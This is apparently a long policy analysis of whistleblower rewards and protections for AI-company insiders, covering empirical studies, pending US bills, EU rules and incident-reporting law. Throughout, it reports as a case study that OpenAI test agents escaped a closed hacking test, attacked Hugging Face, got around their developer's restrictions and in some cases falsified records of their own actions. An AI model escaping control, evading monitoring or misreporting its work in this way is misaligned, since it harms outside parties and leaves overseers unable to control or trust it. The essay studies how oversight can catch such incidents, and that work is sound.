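*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence that the money itself matters. American appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, so rewards are easier to collect in some parts of the country than in others. The study used these rulings to compare whistleblowing under stronger and weaker incentives. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share, and a larger share settled. If rewards had mainly attracted bad cases, both shares should have fallen.

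Whistleblowers also seem to make enforcement more effective. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with whistleblowers started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Some of this could be because serious frauds upset more employees and so attract more whistleblowers.

### Do rewards prevent fraud?

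A reward programme that exposes fraud does more good if it also makes companies behave better for fear that employees will report them. This deterrent effect is harder to measure, since nobody can count the frauds that never come to light.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that were newly exposed to whistleblower rewards when the SEC programme began with companies already exposed to similar rewards under state laws. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. This estimate relies on the two groups being similar in other respects, and Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at about the same time.

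*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) compares spending by Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans, on treatments involved in several large whistleblower cases with its spending on similar treatments. Settlements worth $1.9 billion led to savings of nearly $19 billion over five years. These were big, successful cases, so the typical lawsuit probably saves much less. But they suggest that the money recovered can be a small part of the benefit.

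None of these studies covers a safety programme. Fraud usually leaves invoices or accounts that an investigator can check, and someone has usually gained money that the state can recover. When an employee reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, there may be no such records and no money to recover.

### What motivates whistleblowers?

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with 26 people who had brought successful qui tam suits against drug companies. Their median reward was about $3 million, but all of them said the money had not motivated them to sue. They cited integrity, justice, public safety and protecting themselves from blame. Half had suffered stress-related health problems, and many felt the payment had not been worth what they went through.

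Whistleblowers who have just received millions of dollars have a reason to emphasise their moral motives. But even if they describe their motives honestly, the reward may have affected their decision to report. A manager who earns $200,000 a year and never works in the industry again loses $4 million in salary over 20 years. She may want to report for moral reasons but only be able to afford to because of the reward.

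*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a wider range of whistleblowers, with AI regulation in mind. The researchers drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and finance. For each case, the researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded up to 58 facts.

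At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) appeared to have a moral motive. Eight (27%) had a financial motive, counting people such as auditors, whose own employers might have rewarded them for finding problems. At least a third had a grudge. Many had more than one motive. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, was the only one who might have acted for money alone.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases in which the researchers could not find out whether it had happened. At least 27% were harassed, at least 20% lost their jobs unfairly and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half of the whistleblowers, though it helped those of at least five. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found even more retaliation among the employees in their study whose names were public, 82% of whom said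 they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

Beri and Baker also looked at why the whistleblowers had hesitated. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and similar shares feared retaliation or losing the respect of people around them.

#### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Beri and Baker recommend rewards, but their sample cannot show that rewards cause people to report. Only four of the 30 people in it had used official channels that could have paid them, which is too few to compare with the rest. The sample also includes no one who discovered wrongdoing and did not report it.

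Suppose 100 employees discover a fraud and no reward is available. Ten report it, all for moral reasons. A reward might have persuaded another 20, or it might have persuaded nobody. Either way, a researcher who studies the ten will find only moral motives. We should therefore expect a high share of moral motives in a sample where hardly anyone could earn a reward, whether or not rewards work.

A list of notable whistleblowers is also more likely to include people who went to the press than people who quietly tipped off an agency. Beri and Baker think this helps explain why only 13% of the whistleblowers they studied wanted anonymity. Dramatic retaliation also makes a better story, so the 57% to 67% figure for retaliation may be too high for whistleblowers in general.

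The researchers acknowledge these limits and base their case for rewards mainly on other work, including economic models and a review of experiments. Their data is more useful for understanding what discourages people from reporting. Someone who doubts that an agency will act has little reason to risk a career, and a larger reward will not help much if the chance of receiving it is close to zero.

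### Do rewards attract false and trivial tips?

Whistleblower rewards attract many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and made awards to 48 people, though those awards were for tips from earlier years. Two people submitted about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips, and had submitted more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

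Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance if the agency rejects them, because rejected tips do not lead to wrongful penalties. They are right about the penalties, but agency staff still have to read the tips. Beri and Baker note complaints that 30 to 50 people handle all the tips the SEC receives.

The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. But this power does not stop someone who sends thousands of worthless tips without ever claiming an award.

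#### AI and the rise in lawsuits

Whistleblowers filed 32% more qui tam suits in 2025 than in 2024, which was already a record year. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) attributes much of the increase to "data miners", outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud, increasingly with AI. Data miners have filed nearly half of all qui tam suits since 2024. If that share applied in both years, everyone else filed around 600 suits a year, compared with about 700 suits in total in 2023. Reports from insiders may therefore not have increased at all.

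AI is also making complaints longer. Scott Marrah, a defence lawyer at Reed Smith, told Bantz that allegations that used to take up a paragraph now fill 10 to 20 pages with citations. Longer complaints take longer to answer, even when they are wrong. Marrah also described clients who received government subpoenas based on AI analysis that lacked context. In one of those cases the government, rather than a whistleblower, had misread the data.

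Most of the people Bantz quotes defend companies for a living, so they have reason to dislike the new suits. A former federal prosecutor among them says the government is "getting overwhelmed", but nobody yet knows how many of the suits will succeed. In April 2026 the Justice Department invited data miners to explain their methods, which suggests it finds at least some of them useful.

*SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see a similar surge in tips to the financial regulators and think some may lead to "compelling" cases. The SEC's total fell slightly in 2026, but a drop in tips from the two most prolific senders could be hiding a surge.

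For anyone designing a new programme, the distinction between insiders and outsiders matters more than the total. Data miners need public data, so rewards should attract fewer speculative outsiders where the evidence exists only on a company's own machines. AI could still help an employee turn a vague worry into an impressive document.

### Do employees bypass their own companies?

Companies worry that an employee who could earn millions from the government will not tell a manager. That would be harmful, because a manager can often fix a problem faster than an agency can. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements.

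Most successful whistleblowers seem to report to their employers first. In the pharmaceutical interviews, 18 of the 22 insiders had done so. According to the SEC's annual report for 2021, more than 75% of the insiders who received awards had either reported internally or known that their managers were already aware of the problem. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, most of whom had no prospect of a reward, started internally, and at least 83% eventually reported externally. Because these figures describe people who eventually went outside, they leave out employees whose companies listened and solved the problem, and so probably understate how often employees report internally.

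Reward rules can encourage employees to report internally. If an employee reports to her company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the earlier date, and she may receive a larger percentage. The Justice Department also gives companies 120 days after an internal report to confess and qualify for leniency, even if the employee has already contacted the department, which gives the company a reason to take the report seriously.

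American law also gives employees a strong reason to report outside the company. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on other, often weaker, protection, so her safest course may be to contact the SEC first, whether or not she wants a reward.

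### Do whistleblowers wait for the penalty to grow?

When an award is a percentage of the sanction, a whistleblower can earn more by letting the wrongdoing continue. If a fraud grows by $10 million a year and the penalty equals the fraud, a whistleblower who expects 20% of the penalty gains $2 million for each year they wait to report. Hanson's proposal for fine-insured bounties has a similar weakness.

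Waiting is risky, however, because another employee may report first. Under the False Claims Act, only the first person to sue over a fraud can normally collect. The SEC rewards only information it does not already have, and it cuts awards for unreasonable delay.

It did so eight times in 2025, a year in which 48 people received awards, so delay is not rare. But people also delay because they are frightened or unsure what they have seen. In Beri and Baker's sample, where few had a reward to wait for, at least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Nobody appears to have measured how much longer people wait when a growing reward is available.

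### Does money displace moral motives?

Paying people to do something they already consider right can make them less willing to do it. When Israeli day-care centres fined parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late. A reward might similarly make an employee feel like a paid informer instead of a conscientious colleague.

Experiments give mixed results. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to wrongdoing at work under different laws. Rewards mattered most when people did not feel strongly about the misconduct. When they found it seriously wrong, money added little and could even discourage them from reporting it. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used a laboratory experiment in which participants could report real misconduct by a manager in the experiment. Rewards made reporting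 considerably more common and did not noticeably weaken the effect of other people's approval or disapproval.

The field evidence is consistent with the second experiment. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger incentives under the False Claims Act increased the number of lawsuits, which should have fallen if money drove away more people than it attracted. But those cases involve fraud, and Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that money is most likely to displace other motives when people already feel a strong duty to act. Employees who believe they have seen a threat to human life may well feel that duty. A small reward may be the worst choice for them, since it could taint the decision to report without making up for a lost career.

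### Why did Britain reject rewards, and what changed?

In 2014 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers in finance. After studying the American programmes, they reported in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* finding no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also thought a scheme would be expensive to run, would benefit only a few people and could undermine companies' internal reporting systems.

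The regulators' claim about evidence was too strong even when they made it, because Dyck, Morse and Zingales had published their comparison of industries four years earlier. It is harder to defend now that researchers have studied the effects of court rulings on lawsuits and of the SEC programme on accounting fraud. The regulators' point about who benefits was stronger. Most people who apply to the SEC for a reward still get nothing, so any country that relies on rewards also needs to protect those people from retaliation.

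British policy has since moved towards rewards. The Competition and Markets Authority, which already paid for information about cartels, raised its maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In 2024 the director of the Serious Fraud Office, Nick Ephgrave, argued publicly for paying whistleblowers.

The largest change came in November 2025, when the tax authority launched a scheme modelled on the American ones. It offers informants 15% to 30% of the extra tax it collects if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. The government has accepted for tax much of what the financial regulators rejected. Rewards are also easiest to introduce for tax, because the state can pay informants from money it would not otherwise have collected.

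## What would rewards for AI insiders require?

An employee who reports that an AI developer's tests are dangerous can currently earn a reward only if the report also exposes something like fraud. The main whistleblower bill in Congress would protect that employee's job but would not reward the report. Adding the usual reward, a share of the penalty, might not change much. Many of the practices that worry AI insiders are legal, and fines for the others are often small compared with what an insider could lose.

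### What can an employee do now?

If one of the OpenAI staff who looked into the 27 June alert had disagreed with the advice to let the test continue and had wanted to tell someone outside the company, four sets of rules might have mattered.

| Route | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Payment for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of any federal, state or local law | A government agency, or someone at the company with authority to act | None |
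| California SB 53 | Employees of advanced-AI developers whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to act | None |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | None |
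| SEC programme | Anyone | A violation of securities law | The SEC | 10–30% of the money collected, if the sanctions exceed $1 million |

Most employees of the leading developers work in California, so section 1102.5 is their main protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it quite strong, but notes that it does not cover a danger that breaks no law. On 27 June nobody had yet broken into Hugging Face, and running a risky test is not in itself illegal. An employee who could report only the risk would have had no protection under this section.

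SB 53 partly fills this gap, but its threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not conventional explosives. LawAI, a legal research group, gives the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on building such explosives. The on-call employee might not have had the right kind of job to qualify, and would have struggled to show in June that the agents threatened a billion dollars of damage.

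The EU protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect someone who goes to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has run an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. But the report must still concern a breach of the AI Act, which largely exempts research models before release. Someone in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law would not easily stop an American company from firing them.

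Only the SEC pays awards, and to earn one the employee would need evidence that OpenAI had broken securities law, for example by telling investors that its tests were secure when managers knew otherwise. An employee could also earn money from a False Claims Act suit if a developer lied about its security to win federal contracts. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with weak cybersecurity. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. The government did not have to show that anyone had broken into the machines, so the case is a useful precedent for rewarding people who report poor security before a breach.

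### What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give employees nationwide the same protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as S.1792, with bipartisan support. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version, H.R.3460. The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

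An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". An employee who found that model weights were stored on a poorly protected server could report it before anyone stole them. The definition doesn't fit the July breach well, because the danger there was what OpenAI's own agents might do to others.

An AI violation is either any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind would help the employee in June, who would not have to name a broken law. They would need to reasonably believe that the escaping agents posed such a danger and that letting the test continue was an inadequate response.

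The danger standard comes from the law that protects federal employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says courts have not interpreted the standard as requiring a looming catastrophe. Illinois and New York already use similar wording to protect private-sector employees, but California, where such wording would matter most for AI, does not.

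The employee could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress, but not to a journalist. If the employer retaliated, the employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. The employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

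Employees could miss the first deadline. They would generally have up to six years to sue, but they would first have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The Act borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which normally allows only 90 days to file.

The Act contains no reward for whistleblowers. Its double back pay depends on the employer's retaliation, not on the value of the report. An engineer on a $240,000 salary who lost six months' pay would receive $240,000 plus interest, while a colleague who made an equally useful report and kept their job would receive nothing.

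### Where the Act stands in Congress

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any senator can block. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the Act was still pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

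The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, appeared the same month and contains a rival provision. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says section 113 of the draft defines an AI violation as a violation of federal law or regulations. Under that definition, an employee who reported a lawful but dangerous test would have no protection. The draft would create new federal duties for developers, including reporting critical safety incidents, so a wider range of dangerous conduct would count as a violation. But those duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

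The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, which DLA Piper thinks could include SB 53. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force because it applies to every industry, but employees could report violations of fewer AI laws. A coalition of whistleblower groups argued in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that Grassley's Act can fulfil its potential only alongside "meaningful AI laws". That is clearly true of the Act's part about violations, but less so of its part about dangers, which applies even where no AI law exists.

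Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the main safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a possible vote on a combined package in December.

### The amendments that whistleblower groups want

Two groups support Grassley's Act but want to strengthen it: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) details their proposals.

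They object first to the phrase about a failure to "appropriately respond", which would make an employee prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. OpenAI could argue that its staff did respond, by investigating the June alert. Courts might take years to decide what counts as an appropriate response, and until then employees would not know whether the law protected them. If the phrase were deleted, an employee would only need to have reasonably believed that there was a substantial and specific danger.

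They would also extend the Act to outsiders who have access to a developer's systems under a written agreement. METR's investigators, for example, worked on OpenAI's premises without pay. If they had reported something to a regulator, OpenAI could have ended their access, and the Act would not help them because OpenAI was not their employer.

Other amendments deal with pressures on employees:

- The law would presume that punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. California already has a similar rule.
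- Foreign employees who lost their visa sponsorship after a report could stay and work in the country for up to two years, and longer while their complaint was pending.
- Developers could not use confidentiality agreements that discourage reports, even if a court would refuse to enforce them.
- A judge could order the company to keep the employee in the job during the case.

The 90-day presumption matters because an employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, she denies the misconduct it alleged, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

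The ban on agreements that discourage reporting copies an SEC rule. An employee who has signed a broad agreement may stay silent without learning that it is unenforceable. The SEC can punish a company for imposing such an agreement even if the agreement never silenced anyone, and one case led to an $18 million penalty.

Gitau and colleagues would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $200 million, or 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A developer could therefore pay far more for firing a whistleblower than for the failure the whistleblower reported. The larger fine can be justified because the state may have no other way to learn of the failure. But the proposal would not give anyone a share of the fine for making the original report.

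### Why is a share of the penalty not enough?

A reward paid from a penalty requires a violation, a case that succeeds and a fine large enough to share. The employee in June had none of these. Even after the break-in, a violation of hacking law or state AI laws would have been hard to prove. Grassley's Act would protect an employee who reported a danger that broke no law, but with no penalty to share, a 30% reward would pay nothing.

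An employee would be more likely to receive an award if their report showed that a developer had ignored its own published safety framework, since SB 53 makes that a violation. If California proved one such violation, imposed the maximum penalty of $1 million and paid the employee 30%, the highest rate the SEC offers, the award would be $300,000. Under the SEC's actual rules, the employee would receive nothing, because sanctions must exceed $1 million.

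An AI employee may have much more at stake than the $300,000 award in the example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares or similar rights he had already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The award would have covered only 15% of what he risked.

| Penalty collected | 10% award | 30% award | Would it replace $2 million of equity? |
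|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | No |
| $5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| $10 million | $1 million | $3 million | Only if the share is at least 20% |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million | Yes |

Kokotajlo's case may be unusual, but equity is a large part of ordinary pay too. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity. The $300,000 award would replace about one year of that equity, which is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000.

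Protecting employees' equity might encourage more reporting than offering a reward. If an employee with $2 million in equity sees a 25% chance of losing it by reporting, the expected loss is $500,000. A $300,000 reward that depends on a case with a 50% chance of success is worth $150,000 on average. If a clear legal rule cut the chance of losing the equity to 10%, the expected loss would fall by $300,000, twice the expected value of the reward.

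The present bills leave it uncertain whether whistleblowers could recover lost equity. A court might count the equity as part of the back pay it doubles, or might decide that private-company shares are too speculative to value. Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back a whistleblower's equity.

Even if a rule prevented all retaliation, reporting could cost employees money. If a report lowers the company's value by 10%, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000. A retaliation claim could not recover that loss, because no one punished the employee, but a reward could make up for it.

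### How could a reward be funded?

#### A share of penalties

Paying whistleblowers a share of penalties has the advantage that the wrongdoer funds the reward and a court or regulator has already confirmed the violation. For AI, a legislature would have to raise the penalties, lower the SEC-style threshold or both. It could also let whistleblowers share other money the state recovers, such as a company's profits from misconduct. None of this would help someone who reported a danger that was legal. Whistleblowers would also have to wait for the case to end, which may take years, and might gain by letting violations accumulate.

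#### A fixed public fund

A government could instead pay a fixed amount for each confirmed report, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Paying $1 million each for ten reports a year would cost $10 million, plus the expense of investigating them. A levy on the largest developers could easily cover that. The payments would have to exceed Britain's £250,000 maximum for cartel tips, because many AI insiders hold equity worth more than that.

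A fixed amount also removes employees' reason to wait for the penalty to grow. But someone would have to decide which dangers deserve payment, without a court's finding to rely on. An official reading the June alert would have seen agents behaving strangely and a company that believed it had the problem under control. Paying only after outsiders had been harmed would give employees a reason to wait for the harm, while paying earlier would sometimes mean paying for false alarms.

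One compromise would be to pay in stages. The employee might get $100,000 once investigators confirmed the facts, and the rest if the danger proved serious enough for the agency to demand changes. The agency would need staff who understand the technology. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends this expertise for any body that receives AI reports, along with deadlines like those in the EU directive, which requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. An employee who hears nothing for a year may reasonably conclude that the fund is not worth the trouble.

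The fund would also need a rule for paying rewards when many people can see the same danger. If 20 employees read the same alert and all report it, splitting $1 million equally would give each of them $50,000. Paying only the first would encourage people to report quickly, but also to report without checking whether the alert meant anything.

#### Private support

Charities can help without waiting for Congress. AIWI offers defence grants and access to lawyers who often work for free. This support doesn't depend on a violation or a successful case, and it helps most when the employee has just lost their income. But it mainly covers costs, so the employee may still end up poorer for having reported.

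A charity could offer a large reward instead, but a private payment for confidential information might look like buying trade secrets. It would also give the developer an easy way to attack the whistleblower's credibility, especially if the donor campaigned against AI or had invested in a competitor. Paying the whistleblower's legal bills is safer because the donor does not need to see the information.

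#### Payment by the developer

Gitau and colleagues suggest that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation could receive future shares early, and compare the incentive this creates to an SEC award. The amount would reflect what AI companies pay, and the state would not need a fund. But like double back pay, the shares would go only to people whose employers punished them, and they might lose value if the report damaged the company.

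### Trade secrets and dangerous information

A useful report about AI security may contain trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who confidentially disclose them to an American government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reported a lawful danger might therefore be protected from dismissal under Grassley's bill but not from a trade-secrets lawsuit. The company could also argue that the disclosure was not the "lawful act" that the bill protects. Ganz and Koch recommend giving whistleblowers immunity for every protected disclosure, which would remove the doubt.

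The 2016 law does not mention foreign officials either. Sending confidential test results to the EU's AI Office would expose an American employee to a risk that sending them to California's attorney general would not.

Developers also have a legitimate interest in keeping some information confidential. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. LawAI suggests creating a government office or hotline that can handle sensitive reports securely. An employee could then report that a model helps people make a biological weapon without revealing the method to anyone else.

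Whistleblower groups are unsure whether the law should ever protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. But Ganz and Koch, who also worked on those amendments, advise against this in their guide from the same month, because such protection has no precedent in the United States. The choice is easier for rewards, because the state can pay only for confidential reports and leave open whether to protect people who speak to the press.

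A reward would also give employees a stronger reason to copy files as proof. The law could limit copying to documents that are reasonably necessary and exclude model weights. In most cases, employees could describe the records and say where they are, and investigators could then demand them from the company.

### Protecting staff in small teams

Anonymity is hard to preserve when few people know the secret. If a regulator had asked OpenAI about the advice given on 27 June, managers looking for the source would have needed to consider only the people who had been on call, even if the tip had been submitted through a lawyer.

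An agency could hide its source by asking for more than it needs, such as every alert from the past three months. Regular inspections would help even more, because a visit would not suggest that anyone had complained. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, would subject large developers to independent audits twice a year and let a federal official order extra ones. Auditors could see unredacted records and speak to staff, so they could check a tip during an ordinary audit.

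A company may also suspect the wrong person. Grassley's Act protects people from retaliation for something they did, so it might not cover a colleague whom managers wrongly blamed. Ganz and Koch would protect anyone the employer believes to be a whistleblower. This seems particularly important in a team of five, where an employer that punishes two or three people will probably include the whistleblower.

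### Who should qualify?

#### Safety staff

Employers sometimes argue that safety researchers are not whistleblowers when they report dangers, because finding dangers is part of their job. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect these reports explicitly. Without that protection, the people who understand the dangers best would be among the easiest for employers to punish.

Deciding whether to pay them is harder, because a researcher who could earn $1 million from the government might be slower to tell a manager who could fix the problem that afternoon. The SEC generally makes compliance staff and internal auditors wait 120 days after reporting a problem internally before they can qualify for an award. A 120-day wait after the June alert would have lasted until 25 October, more than three months after the agents reached Hugging Face. The SEC makes an exception when a report is needed to prevent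 substantial harm to investors. An AI programme would need a similar exception for harm to the public, and probably a wait of days rather than months.

#### Outside testers

The SEC already rewards outsiders, and outside testers of AI models may notice dangers that employees have missed or learned to ignore. But developers often choose who tests their models, and some might stop inviting testers if every tester could earn a large sum by reporting what they saw. Protecting testers from retaliation carries less of this risk, and a law that required developers to admit auditors would remove most of it.

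#### People at fault

The staff who advised that the June run could continue would know more about that decision than anyone else. Excluding everyone who made a mistake from rewards would discourage these people from reporting what happened, but paying them in full could reward the carelessness that caused the problem. For honest mistakes, it seems sensible to reduce the award, as the SEC does for people who took part in the wrongdoing. Someone who deliberately disabled a safeguard should receive nothing. Otherwise, an employee could create a danger and then collect the reward for reporting it.

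### How do bug bounties differ?

AI developers already run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who find flaws in their software. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum payout to $172,000, including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That maximum applies only to exceptional findings. The normal base payment for a critical flaw in a product such as ChatGPT is at most $30,000.

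Someone who found a weakness in OpenAI's software could earn a bounty under this programme. An employee who reported that managers had ignored an alert could not expect one, because the company receives the report and decides what to pay. Uber used its bounty programme to pay hackers for their silence after they stole its data. A whistleblower reward avoids this problem because the information goes to someone the company does not control.

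Bug bounties show that a reward can work without a violation or any harm. OpenAI pays according to how serious a flaw is and offers bonuses for high-quality reports. A public fund could set its payments in a similar way, but its reports would be harder to check. A researcher can often prove a software flaw by reproducing it, while the only evidence of a bad management decision may be conflicting accounts from employees.

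## How can penalties, rewards and incident reporting be combined?

A duty to report incidents should bring out what the whole company knows, not just what one employee would disclose for a whistleblower reward, without anyone having to risk a career. Three American states impose such a duty on AI developers, but they define it so narrowly that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. Congress is considering broader duties. Whichever version becomes law, developers are more likely to obey it if hiding an incident leaves them worse off than reporting it, and both penalties and rewards can help bring that about.

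### What must developers report now?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law known as SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws define the term in the same way:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
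- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after harm has occurred. If thieves copied the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of these states until someone used the model to hurt people.

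The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of that category's requirements and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July no outsider knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that some agents falsified records of their own actions, which makes deception easier to argue now.

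The requirement about tests is probably met too. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it was trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which these laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An intrusion with limited losses falls far short of that. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make the requirement easier to meet. According to NPR, the state cites possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, and a court that took this danger seriously might also see the July attack as evidence of a greater catastrophic risk.

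More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a developer doesn't have to report an incident until it knows its model was deceptive and dangerous, even though the report is meant to help determine that.

This may be partly because California was thinking mainly about released products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment. SB 53 does cover internal use in one other way, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. But the developers write these assessments themselves, so an escape will appear in them only if the developer thinks it matters.

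Even a compulsory report can be very short. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. The first annual anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

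### Wider duties in Europe and Congress

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has not, adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, is five days. The act largely exempts research models before release, so any duty to report the July attack would have depended on the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

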